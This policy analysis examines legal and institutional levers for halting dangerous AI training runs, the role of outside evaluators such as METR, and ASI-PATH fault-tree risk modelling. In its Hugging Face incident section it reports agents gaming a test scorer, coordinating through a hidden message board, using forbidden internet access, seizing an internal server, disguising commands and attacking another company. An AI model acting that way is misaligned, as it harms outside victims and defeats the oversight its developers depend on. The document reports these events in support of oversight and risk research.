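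Putting clauses the president opposes into a defence bill has worked before, though it does not guarantee success. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021 by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Those members were voting for military pay and weapons as well as the clauses he disliked. A short AI clause might survive in a similar bill, but a rule that stopped the largest training runs could lead Republicans to vote against the whole bill.

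Congressional committees could use hearings and subpoenas to ask which models a company is training, how much computing capacity it is using and which safety tests it chose not to publish. Somebody who defies a subpoena can face up to a year in prison, but Trump's Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute. The Senate can also enforce its own subpoenas in court, as it successfully did in 2016 against the chief executive of Backpage, a classified advertising site.

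The Senate also votes on senior appointments. A nominee with the support of all 44 Republicans still needs six Democratic votes, with Vance breaking the tie. Senators could use their votes to get commitments from the next head of an agency that handles AI. Trump can fill some posts with acting officials for months, which weakens this leverage.

### Controlling chips

Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China. It can add a product quickly by writing to the manufacturer. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that sales of the H20 chip to China now needed a licence, and within a week Nvidia warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion. The government can loosen the rules just as easily. It allowed H20 sales again that summer, and in January 2026 it began to consider licences for the more powerful H200 case by case.

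Chip smuggling is a persistent problem. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* proposed using chips' location features to detect smuggling. Renting is harder to stop, because a Chinese company can train a model on chips in a third country without bringing them into China.

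Export controls can slow a foreign rival, and they might slow many at once if the Netherlands also kept restricting ASML's machines. They cannot stop a US developer from using American machines, because the statute covers exports and transfers abroad, not domestic sales. Chip controls therefore affect the wrong companies for an analyst who worries most about the leading projects, which are mainly American. They could still help indirectly by making the leading companies less afraid that a pause would let China overtake them.

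### Paying for safety work

Governments can pay for research that companies underfund. The UK's Alignment Project began in July 2025 with £15 million for work on keeping advanced systems under control. The US plan called for a federal programme on understanding and controlling AI models. This funding is small compared with developers' budgets, but it can achieve more on questions that no company has a reason to answer, such as how to check a rival's safety claims.

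Governments also have resources that are hard to buy. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* lists classified intelligence and expertise in nuclear, chemical and biological defence. Federal scientists could use these to test whether a model helps someone make weapons, while a company would have to guess.

### Emergency powers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president demand information from companies and require them to fill government orders before others. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Act to make companies report AI training runs above 10^26 operations. President Donald Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, so an analyst should check that a power is in force before relying on it.

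The Defense Production Act exists to get companies to produce things. In February 2026, the Defense Department threatened to use it against Anthropic to obtain Claude without the company's limits on military use. A president could try to use the Act to stop a dangerous run instead, by ordering cloud companies to give a defence project the machines that the run needed. The developer's lawyers would argue that this was a pretext, and no court has considered such an order.

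The president can also declare an emergency over a foreign threat and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. This power might reach a foreign investor or customer, but it is poorly suited to a US company training AI models in the US. The Supreme Court has also read the statute behind this power narrowly, ruling in February 2026 that it does not authorise tariffs.

In 1952 the Court also ruled against President Harry Truman, 55 days after he seized most of the country's steel mills during the Korean War without Congress's approval. An unlawful order could therefore delay a training run by weeks, unless a judge suspended the order at once. But unlawful orders are an uncomfortable basis for safety policy, because a president could use them in the same way to interfere with any company he disliked.

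British ministers have a clearer power under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. They can make emergency regulations, including bans on specified activities, when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or security, existing law is inadequate and the need is urgent. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. No government has used this part of the Act, even for COVID-19.

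### Could a government stop a dangerous run tomorrow?

Suppose a developer starts a training run tomorrow that officials have good reason to think dangerous, and the company refuses to stop it.

| Jurisdiction | Could it lawfully stop the run? | The fastest thing it could try |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Probably not, without evidence of a crime or an existing legal violation | An FTC request for an injunction, or an emergency order that the company would challenge |
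| California and New York | No, under their AI laws | A lawsuit over missing or false reports |
| European Union | No clear power over training | Keep the finished model off the European market |
| United Kingdom | Possibly, if the machines are in the UK | Emergency regulations |
| China | Yes, in practice | An order from the regulator or the police |

The Chinese government's ability to stop a leading Chinese project depends less on any AI statute than on broad security and emergency laws and on courts that rarely restrain the central government. Whether Beijing would choose to do so is a separate question.

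The gap matters most in the United States, where the leading developers are. In principle, it would be fairly simple to close. Congress could let a named official halt a run for 14 days on written evidence of serious danger, and a judge would decide on any extension. A company could tolerate an occasional mistaken order of that length, since Anthropic has already chosen a longer delay. The power would be of little use unless developers also had to report large runs before they start, because the official might otherwise learn of a run too late.

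### Whether regulation pushes the work elsewhere

Opponents of such laws argue that developers will move to places with weaker rules, which would cost a country the industry without making anyone safer. There is some evidence for this. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asia to access Nvidia chips. European privacy law offers a milder example. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, 2021) found that investment in EU technology ventures fell relative to investment in American ones after the law took effect.

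Evidence from environmental law weakens the claim that stricter rules drive factories abroad. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, 2017), a review of studies on the question, found some losses in trade and jobs, mainly in the most polluting industries, but the effects were small compared with other influences on where companies operate.

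Both effects occurred in the early history of genetic engineering. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier kinds of research on recombinant DNA for several months, and in 1977 it passed the country's first local safety law for such research. In 1978 a Harvard team moved an experiment on the human insulin gene to a British military laboratory because US federal rules required stricter containment than Harvard had. But Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, and companies that settled there at least knew the rules.

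How much AI work would move to escape a law depends on what triggers it. The EU's rules apply to anyone who sells a model in Europe, so a company that moved its laboratory from Paris to Texas would still have to follow them unless it gave up its European customers. A rule that applied only to machines in California would be easy to avoid, because developers already train in other states. A US-wide rule would be harder to escape, because a company moving abroad would need permission to export its chips, and a new data centre can take years to get power.

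The length of the restriction also affects whether companies move abroad to escape it. Nobody would rebuild a frontier project abroad because of a 14-day stop, but a company might spend several years and many billions of dollars doing so if the ban were permanent. Some of its researchers could leave much sooner for a foreign rival that already had the necessary computers.

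## What evaluators, auditors and review boards can do

A government that wants to stop a dangerous training run needs evidence about that run, and evaluators and the developer's own staff are the most likely to have it. Most oversight bodies cannot stop anything themselves, but they can find faults for the developer to fix or give evidence to somebody with the authority to act.

### Seeing, reporting, advising and vetoing

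An oversight body can have up to four powers:

- Seeing: it can examine models, records or staff that the public cannot.
- Reporting: it can tell outsiders what it found without the developer's permission.
- Advising: it can recommend what a developer or government should do.
- Vetoing: it can stop a training run, internal use of a model or a release.

Announcements often make these powers hard to tell apart. For example, the outside auditors promised in the White House Accord can only examine and advise, although the promise sounds like a restraint on the companies.

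| Body | See | Report | Advise | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | What developers agree to show | Partly, within its agreements | Yes | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | What developers agree to show | Partly, within its agreements | Yes | No |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what internal risk staff see | Yes, apart from narrow redactions | Yes | No |
| Other private evaluators | What their contracts allow | Depends on the contract | Yes | No |
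| Financial-style auditors | Records relevant to the audit | Mainly to the client | Yes | No, but they can refuse to certify |
| Courts | Evidence they order the parties to produce | Yes, mostly in public | Rarely | Yes, once someone sues |
| Campaign groups | Public documents and leaks | Yes | Yes | No |

Courts are the only bodies in the table with a veto, but they cannot start a case themselves. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, an internal body, can halt a release.

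### Government institutes and private evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's science department, tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking and helping people make biological weapons. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation does similar work inside the Commerce Department. Both depend on voluntary agreements, which companies can be slow to honour. In November 2023 leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most had not given the UK institute that access.

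When developers cooperate, the institutes can be useful quickly. In 2025 the US center found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Those flaws were specific and took little effort to fix. A developer would have to give up much more to act on a finding that a model was too dangerous to train further, and neither institute could force it to do so.

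Private evaluators work in much the same way. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the nonprofit examine their most capable internal models and the raw text those models write as they reason. METR could therefore study systems that no customer had used and that release rules would not have covered.

Apollo Research (2026), another evaluator, argues that outsiders need to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. It warns that without deeper access, governments and evaluators may be unable to check a developer's claims about loss of control.

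Deeper access also creates a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to limit what they share, but they can also cite security to hide embarrassing results, and outsiders will struggle to tell which they are doing.

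### Who caught the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack is the best test so far of how these bodies work after something goes wrong. Hugging Face, the victim, publicly disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported an intrusion driven "end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", but did not yet know whose system it was.

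OpenAI's technical report describes several earlier chances to notice the problem:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a cyber test, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software server, and shut it down |
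| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 19 to 20 July | New alerts led OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that the company "missed and failed to act on". OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Monitoring therefore produced useful information that did not reach anyone who would stop the tests.

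OpenAI investigated the attack itself, with help from the security company CrowdStrike. OpenAI's lawyers hired CrowdStrike, a common arrangement that can make an expert's work harder for opponents in a lawsuit to obtain. OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to examine the agents' behaviour.

### What METR could and could not check

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They read material from about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth about $400,000.

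The investigators found that most of the agents' effort went into cheating on a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. The agents looked for ways to fool the automated scorer, and about 700 eventually joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway. Agents successfully disguised commands in about 7% of the transcripts, all in small experiments.

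Agents that OpenAI intended to isolate from one another achieved things together that none could have done alone, and a risk analysis that estimates the danger of each agent separately would miss this. But the agents' aim was narrow. METR found no plan to escape human control for its own sake, so the case supports concern about coordination and access more than a forecast of deliberate takeover.

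OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. Several of the questions that matter most to a regulator were outside the scope:

- whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern
- how it arose in training
- how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation worked
- whether its planned repairs would be enough
- what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July

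The official dates were 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives only the shorter period. The public therefore knows about the June decision to let a test continue because OpenAI chose to disclose it. METR had no mandate to judge that decision and did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

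The investigators also could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had closed off access to it, and they could not collect records directly from OpenAI's systems. They had far too much text to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR warns that these agents made mistakes and probably influenced its impressions. It also could not rule out that the attacking agents had altered some records, although it thought this unlikely.

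METR's right to describe these limits improved the investigation. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. METR noted in a draft that this set was incomplete. OpenAI then invited METR back and provided a second set of 1,196 transcripts, which partly overlapped with the first.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for weeks or months instead of testing a finished model from outside. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving such evaluators access comparable to an employee's. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

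Anthropic has gone further in keeping that promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot block METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted text.

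METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic's lowest tier, which includes the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, covers narrow investigations, and its evaluators need the company's approval to publish. The middle tier gives evaluators more information and lets them publish without approval.

OpenAI's version is narrower. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four assessors, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the agreements in detail. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will spend four months checking whether models might secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce will review the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

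| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an internal risk team's | Selected models, records and researchers for each project |
| Questions | Risks, incidents and company practices | A scope agreed for each project |
| Publication | No company veto, narrow redactions | Varies. Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Does anyone check whether the company keeps its own safety promises? | METR can report on this | None of the four projects does |

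The last row shows the most serious shortfall. The assessors may learn a lot about OpenAI's models without learning whether its managers followed their own rules. thezvi also notes that the assessors do not have access to the company's internal chat and can talk only to certain staff. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

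These are still useful projects, and no law required OpenAI to start them. The follow-up with Transluce, planned for early 2027, would include information on how test results affect release decisions. OpenAI and Transluce have yet to settle how that will work, so an analyst could help by proposing what the assessors should see.

### The comparison with bank supervisors

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The two groups are alike mostly in that they work inside the institution, where they can follow problems as they develop instead of arriving after a disaster.

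METR has none of the powers at Anthropic that examiners and their regulator have at a US national bank. US law lets an examiner inspect all of the bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The regulator can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice and can remove executives. The regulator also sets the fees the bank pays, and the bank cannot replace an examiner it dislikes.

METR has one advantage over bank examiners, which is that it can publish. Examiners' findings are normally confidential, so the public may learn about them only after a bank fails. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings from the Federal Reserve, about three times the average for similar banks. The supervisors had noticed serious problems and had the authority to require the bank to fix them, but they acted too slowly. Giving an AI evaluator a veto would likewise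 not guarantee that it used the veto in time.

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He is right if an audit means checking everything, but six people could check a few claims thoroughly, such as whether Anthropic observes its 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research. They would do better to publish which claims they checked than to give a general opinion on the company's safety.

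### Audits required by law

A law can make audits mandatory. California's legislature passed such a requirement in 2024 in SB 1047, but the governor vetoed the bill. A developer would have had to hire and pay an auditor every year to check its compliance with the law. The public would have received a redacted report, while the attorney general could have obtained the full version and sued over violations. An unfavorable audit would not by itself have stopped a training run.

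Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, which is too late to affect the training decisions of 2027. Yearly audits may also be too slow. Anthropic changed its safety policy five times in 2026, so an auditor could spend months checking a version no longer in force. An analyst advising Illinois officials should look first at who chooses the auditor, who receives the unredacted report and what penalty follows a failed audit.

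Two California bills take different approaches:

| Bill, as drafted in 2025 | Who is paid, and by whom | What is checked | Consequence of a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Private certifiers, by developers that seek certification | Whether a developer meets the certifier's safety standards | The developer can lose a legal defence in some injury and property lawsuits |
| AB 1405 | Auditors, under whichever law requires the audit | The auditor's registration and conduct | The state can act against the auditor |

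Certification under SB 813 would be voluntary, but developers would have a reason to seek it because it would help them in court. Certifiers could, however, compete for customers by being lenient. AB 1405 would make auditors register and give the public a way to report their misconduct, but it would not itself require any developer to have an audit. Both bills could change before becoming law, so an analyst should cite the version being discussed.

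Good experimental evidence shows that it matters who pays auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues randomly selected some plants, assigned auditors to them, paid those auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

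The lesson probably carries over to AI, although safety audits would be harder to check. An inspector can discover that an auditor lied by measuring a chimney's smoke again, but nobody has an equally reliable test of whether a model is safe. Random rechecks would work better for factual claims, such as whether a developer logged incidents or ran the tests it promised.

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture illustrates a possible conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. The two companies already run a joint business group. US securities rules would generally bar an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if the two had that kind of direct business relationship. No equivalent rule covers Anthropic's safety evaluators,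 although a group of evaluators has called for one in an open letter.

### Boards that review research before it starts

Barrett and Baum proposed review boards that would judge how risky an ASI project was before it started. A board could forbid the project, direct money towards safer work or set rules for publishing the results. The nearest precedent is the US funding review for risky biological research.

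In Barrett and Baum's model, boards can prevent a project from building the first self-improving AI, or require it to have some means of containing a superintelligence. The model links boards to each type of project separately because their influence would vary. A board might easily find a large project with its own buildings and budget, but have little control over a system that emerged from networks already in use.

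A review board might misjudge the risk, have no authority in other countries, or never hear of a secret project.

The events of 2026 make the first weakness look worse. OpenAI's on-call staff knew in June that agents were using an improvised message board to get around their network, but let the test continue. A review board would have had to decide earlier and with less information. It might also have reviewed only new training projects, and so never considered what OpenAI called "routine testing".

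Even a fairly accurate board would block a lot of harmless work. Suppose 40 projects apply in a year, two of them are dangerous, and the board blocks 80% of the dangerous projects and 10% of the safe ones. On average it would block 1.6 dangerous projects and 3.8 safe ones, so fewer than a third of its refusals would be justified. That could still be worthwhile if a catastrophe were sufficiently likely and the delays were short. But developers would complain constantly, and most of their complaints would be correct.

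The limit on a national board's jurisdiction matters less while most of the leading projects are American. But a US board would not cover Chinese developers, and American companies would cite these competitors when asking for leniency. Barrett and Baum suggest closing this gap with a treaty, which would need a way to verify that other countries' boards were doing their job.

Secrecy is now a problem at well-known companies too. The model behind the attack on Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A board should therefore require developers to register internal models and risky tests as well as planned products.

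### Protecting the people who report problems

Employees can reveal a hidden project or a broken promise even when no evaluator has permission to investigate. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who files a report.

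SB 53 protects whistleblowers who report to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with authority to deal with the problem. It does not specifically cover disclosures to METR, a journalist or a campaign group. EU whistleblower law has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but it will mostly help people who work in Europe.

This limit may matter at OpenAI. According to thezvi, the company recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with METR's Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. It is unclear from the public evidence whether the dismissals were justified, but they could still discourage other employees from speaking frankly to evaluators. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, says that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements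 in access that Altman had already promised publicly.

Contracts can silence staff as well. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents let it cancel the vested shares of departing employees who refused to promise not to criticise it. The company released former staff from those promises after Vox revealed them. To help evaluators get honest answers, lawmakers could extend legal protection to employees who speak to an approved evaluator, even if what they say proves mistaken.

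### Can an evaluator who needs permission be independent?

Critics argue that evaluators who depend on a developer's consent cannot be independent. The developer chooses them, decides what they may examine and can refuse to invite them again. METR provides some of the best evidence for this concern. It stands by the conclusions of its Hugging Face report, but says it knew the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction.

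METR is also fairly well protected against financial pressure. Its *Featured Research* says that it does not accept payment for its work with developers, although it accepts access and free model use. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It could therefore keep operating if it lost OpenAI's goodwill, but it would lose the access OpenAI gives it, which donors cannot replace.

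METR's record suggests that it will criticise companies that give it access. METR (2026) concluded in May that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, and it did not address the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. In October, METR also published new weaknesses it had helped find in OpenAI's internal monitoring. These cases suggest that evaluators who need a company's consent do not always report favourably on it.

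Consent has a larger effect on which questions evaluators ask. METR's account of how the agents coordinated deserves considerable trust, because METR saw most of the relevant records and described the gaps. But METR did not report on whether OpenAI has fixed its safeguards, because the agreement excluded that question, so the lack of criticism is no evidence that they are fixed. A developer with something serious to hide is also less likely to invite evaluators. An analyst should therefore read the scope of an evaluation before its findings, and should not treat the companies that agree to evaluation as typical of those that refuse.

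METR has asked companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wants to go further and give investigators the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, with a law requiring it if necessary.

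That would answer most of the objection. The NTSB can investigate without an airline's permission, demand records and publish its findings. It still relies on manufacturers' engineers for technical help, so an AI investigator with a strong legal right to investigate would still not be fully self-sufficient. The board cannot ground an aircraft or fine an airline, and other authorities make those decisions. Congress could create a similar investigator for AI without giving anyone a new power to stop a training run, which might make the bill easier to pass.

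## Building a risk model and comparing one decision maker's options

An investigator's findings are useful to a government or company only if someone can work out how much the findings change the estimated risk and which option they support. A risk model helps by splitting a catastrophe into events that people can study separately. An analyst can then estimate how much each option would reduce the overall risk.

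### ASI-PATH as a fault tree

A fault tree starts with the outcome to be avoided and works down through the events that could cause it. Logic gates connect the events. An AND gate means every event below it must happen, while an OR gate means any one is enough.

The outcome at the top of ASI-PATH is an ASI catastrophe. Barrett and Baum put six conditions beneath it and connect them with AND:

1. Recursive self-improvement can in fact produce a superintelligence.
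2. People create a seed AI that can improve itself that far.
3. Containment fails, and the ASI gains a decisive strategic advantage.
4. People fail to make the AI's goals safe.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the ASI from causing a catastrophe.

Preventing any one of these conditions would prevent the catastrophe, but nobody can change condition 1, and Bostrom argues that nobody could deter an ASI that already had a decisive strategic advantage.

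To get a probability from the tree, an analyst multiplies the probabilities of the six conditions:

P = P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄ × P₅ × P₆

The analyst has to estimate each probability assuming that the earlier conditions hold. For example, P₄ is the chance that an AI has unsafe goals given that it has already escaped containment, and such an AI may well be more likely than the average AI to have them.

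Barrett and Baum warn that numbers meant to represent ignorance depend on the structure of the model. An analyst who knows nothing about the conditions in a tree might enter 50% for each. With six conditions, that gives a risk of 1.6%, but grouping the same conditions into three gives 12.5%.

OR gates appear lower down. People could create a seed AI by designing something new, by copying a human brain in software, or by some other route. If two independent routes each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.7 × 0.7) = 51%. Blocking either route alone cuts this by 21 points, to 30%, and then blocking the other removes the remaining 30. Measures against alternative routes can therefore reduce the risk by more together than the sum of their separate reductions.

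The choice of gate can matter more than any of the probabilities. ASI-PATH lists four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI, such as making its goals stable or keeping it open to further training. Barrett and Baum aren't sure whether one would be enough or all four are necessary, so they label the gate "AND/OR?". Suppose each measure has a 30% chance of failing, independently of the others. If any one is enough, the chance of overall failure is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. If all four are necessary, it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Barrett and Baum suggest running the model both ways, perhaps assigning a probability to each version.

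The containment branch has a similar problem, apparently by accident. Their text says that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail "or" if the containment of the finished superintelligence fails, but then describes a failure that requires both. If each independently has a 50% chance of failing, the chance that containment fails is 75% with OR and 25% with AND. AND fits their definition better, because an ASI that took off but stayed contained would have no decisive advantage. Anyone who puts numbers into the model should choose between OR and AND first.

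### Attaching each actor's lever

A fault tree has no place for choices, so ASI-PATH adds an influence diagram. Its decision nodes represent things that somebody can choose, and arrows run from each one to the events it affects. Barrett and Baum include five decisions as examples:

| Decision in ASI-PATH | What it influences | Who has a comparable lever today |
|---|---|---|
| Set up review boards | Each route to a seed AI, and whether anyone creates an ASI without containment | Developers, who can refuse to start a run. Governments could, with new licensing laws |
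| Encourage safety research | Whether attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail | Developers, governments and foundations, through staff and money |
| Confine the AI | Whether an ASI escapes | Developers, by isolating the machines it runs on |
| Use AIs to restrain other AIs | Whether an ASI escapes | Developers, by using AI to monitor AI |
| Enhance human abilities | Whether people can limit a slow takeoff | Nobody, at present |

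Every decision, including the one on review boards, has a separate arrow to each event it influences. Safety research has 30 arrows, one for each combination of three approaches to safe goals, five ways to fail and two stages (before and during takeoff). For example, more funding might do a lot to persuade developers to attempt a safety proof before takeoff, but little to fix a mistaken theory once takeoff has begun.

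Analysts can add other levers. For example, a chip supplier that withholds chips affects both condition 2 and the part of the containment branch where an AI takes off by acquiring more hardware.

An analyst needs to draw several arrows from a delay because it can affect the risk in more than one way. Postponing a training run by six weeks hardly changes whether someone eventually creates a seed AI, but it gives safety researchers more time, which lowers P₄. Some researchers argue that an earlier takeoff would be slower and easier to contain because the available hardware would be worse, so a delay could also raise P₃. Drawing only the arrow to safety research would assume that delay reduces the risk.

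Dates are awkward to show in a fault tree, so Barrett and Baum also use event trees, which start from the present and branch into possible futures. An event tree can include, for instance, a separate probability of a breakthrough in each year.

Oversight bodies' reports belong in the diagram as arrows into somebody else's decision node, which represent what that person knows when choosing.

### Where the probabilities come from

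The original ASI-PATH has no probabilities. Barrett and Baum considered many of the probabilities highly uncertain and thought rigorous estimates would require much more research. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute also says in its plain-language summary that analysts could estimate how well each intervention works once they had the numbers.

There are no past ASI catastrophes to count, so most of the numbers have to come from expert elicitation, a structured way of asking people for probabilities. A good example of the procedure is in Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, whose second author is Steve Barrett, not the Anthony Barrett behind ASI-PATH. It works roughly as follows:

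1. The analyst defines each event precisely enough that two experts would agree on whether it had happened.
2. Each expert privately estimates a most likely value and a range.
3. The experts compare their reasons and then revise their estimates privately.
4. The analyst fits a probability distribution to each answer.
5. A computer draws random values from all the distributions thousands of times, a method called Monte Carlo simulation, to show the range of possible results.

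Choosing the experts is difficult. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 22 specialists who said that few people have deep knowledge of both AI and the relevant danger. Barrett and Baum suggest that ASI specialists help design the tree and that specialists in technological forecasting estimate the numbers. They also want the model to include intermediate steps that analysts can check against events, because AI experts have often made poor forecasts.

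Some analysts use language models to simulate experts, which is cheap. But Jackson and colleagues point out that this is circular, because the models are built in the same way as the systems they are assessing. The method seems especially unwise for estimating whether AI would deceive people.

The simplest way to combine estimates is to treat each expert's opinion as a set of trials. Suppose expert A's view of containment is equivalent to having seen 2 failures in 10 trials, and expert B's to 6 in 10. Pooling them gives 8 failures in 20, or 40%. If A has done better on test questions with known answers, the analyst might count A's trials twice, which gives (2 × 2 + 6) / (2 × 10 + 10) = 10/30, or 33%.

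New evidence can be added in the same way. If 10 real tests produced 5 failures, the equally weighted estimate would become 13 in 30, or 43%. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) calls this kind of Bayesian updating the natural framework for AI risk, because developers keep producing new models and test results. But ten tests on a current model should count for much less than ten trials on a superintelligence.

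### When to leave disagreeing experts apart

Pooling works best when experts share a general picture and differ over details. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and specialists whose general pictures differed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. The ordinary average is about 10%, while the geometric average, which some forecasters prefer, is about 1.5%. Neither average matches either group's view, and the choice between two reasonable formulas changes the answer more than sixfold.

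Barrett and Baum advise against merging opinions when the experts start from different fundamental assumptions, because the average hides those assumptions. The analyst should instead find out which assumption matters most and show how the result depends on it. This is especially useful when experts with different assumptions would choose different options.

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, apply ASI-PATH to a dispute between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The two disagree about three of the six conditions:

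- Containment: Bostrom expects a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to take over. Goertzel thinks that an AI of middling intelligence would be a poor liar and would reveal its bad values while people could still shut it down.
- Making goals safe: Bostrom thinks human values are extremely hard to build into a machine. Goertzel thinks they are harder to learn than most concepts, but not extraordinarily so.
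- The AI's own changes: Bostrom expects an AI to protect whatever goals it has. Goertzel thinks superintelligent minds might converge on similar values, which people might find acceptable.

Baum and colleagues translated these positions into probabilities themselves, then weighted each position by how convincing they found it. For convenience, they set the probability of each of the other three conditions to 1.

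| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.51 |
| People fail to make the goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.905 |
| Risk of catastrophe | 51% | 10% | | 25% |

The 25% is too rough to quote as a forecast. Baum and colleagues say that they made the estimates with little effort, that some could be wrong by several orders of magnitude, and that the total is probably too high because people might never create a seed AI. Bostrom and Goertzel could also both be wrong.

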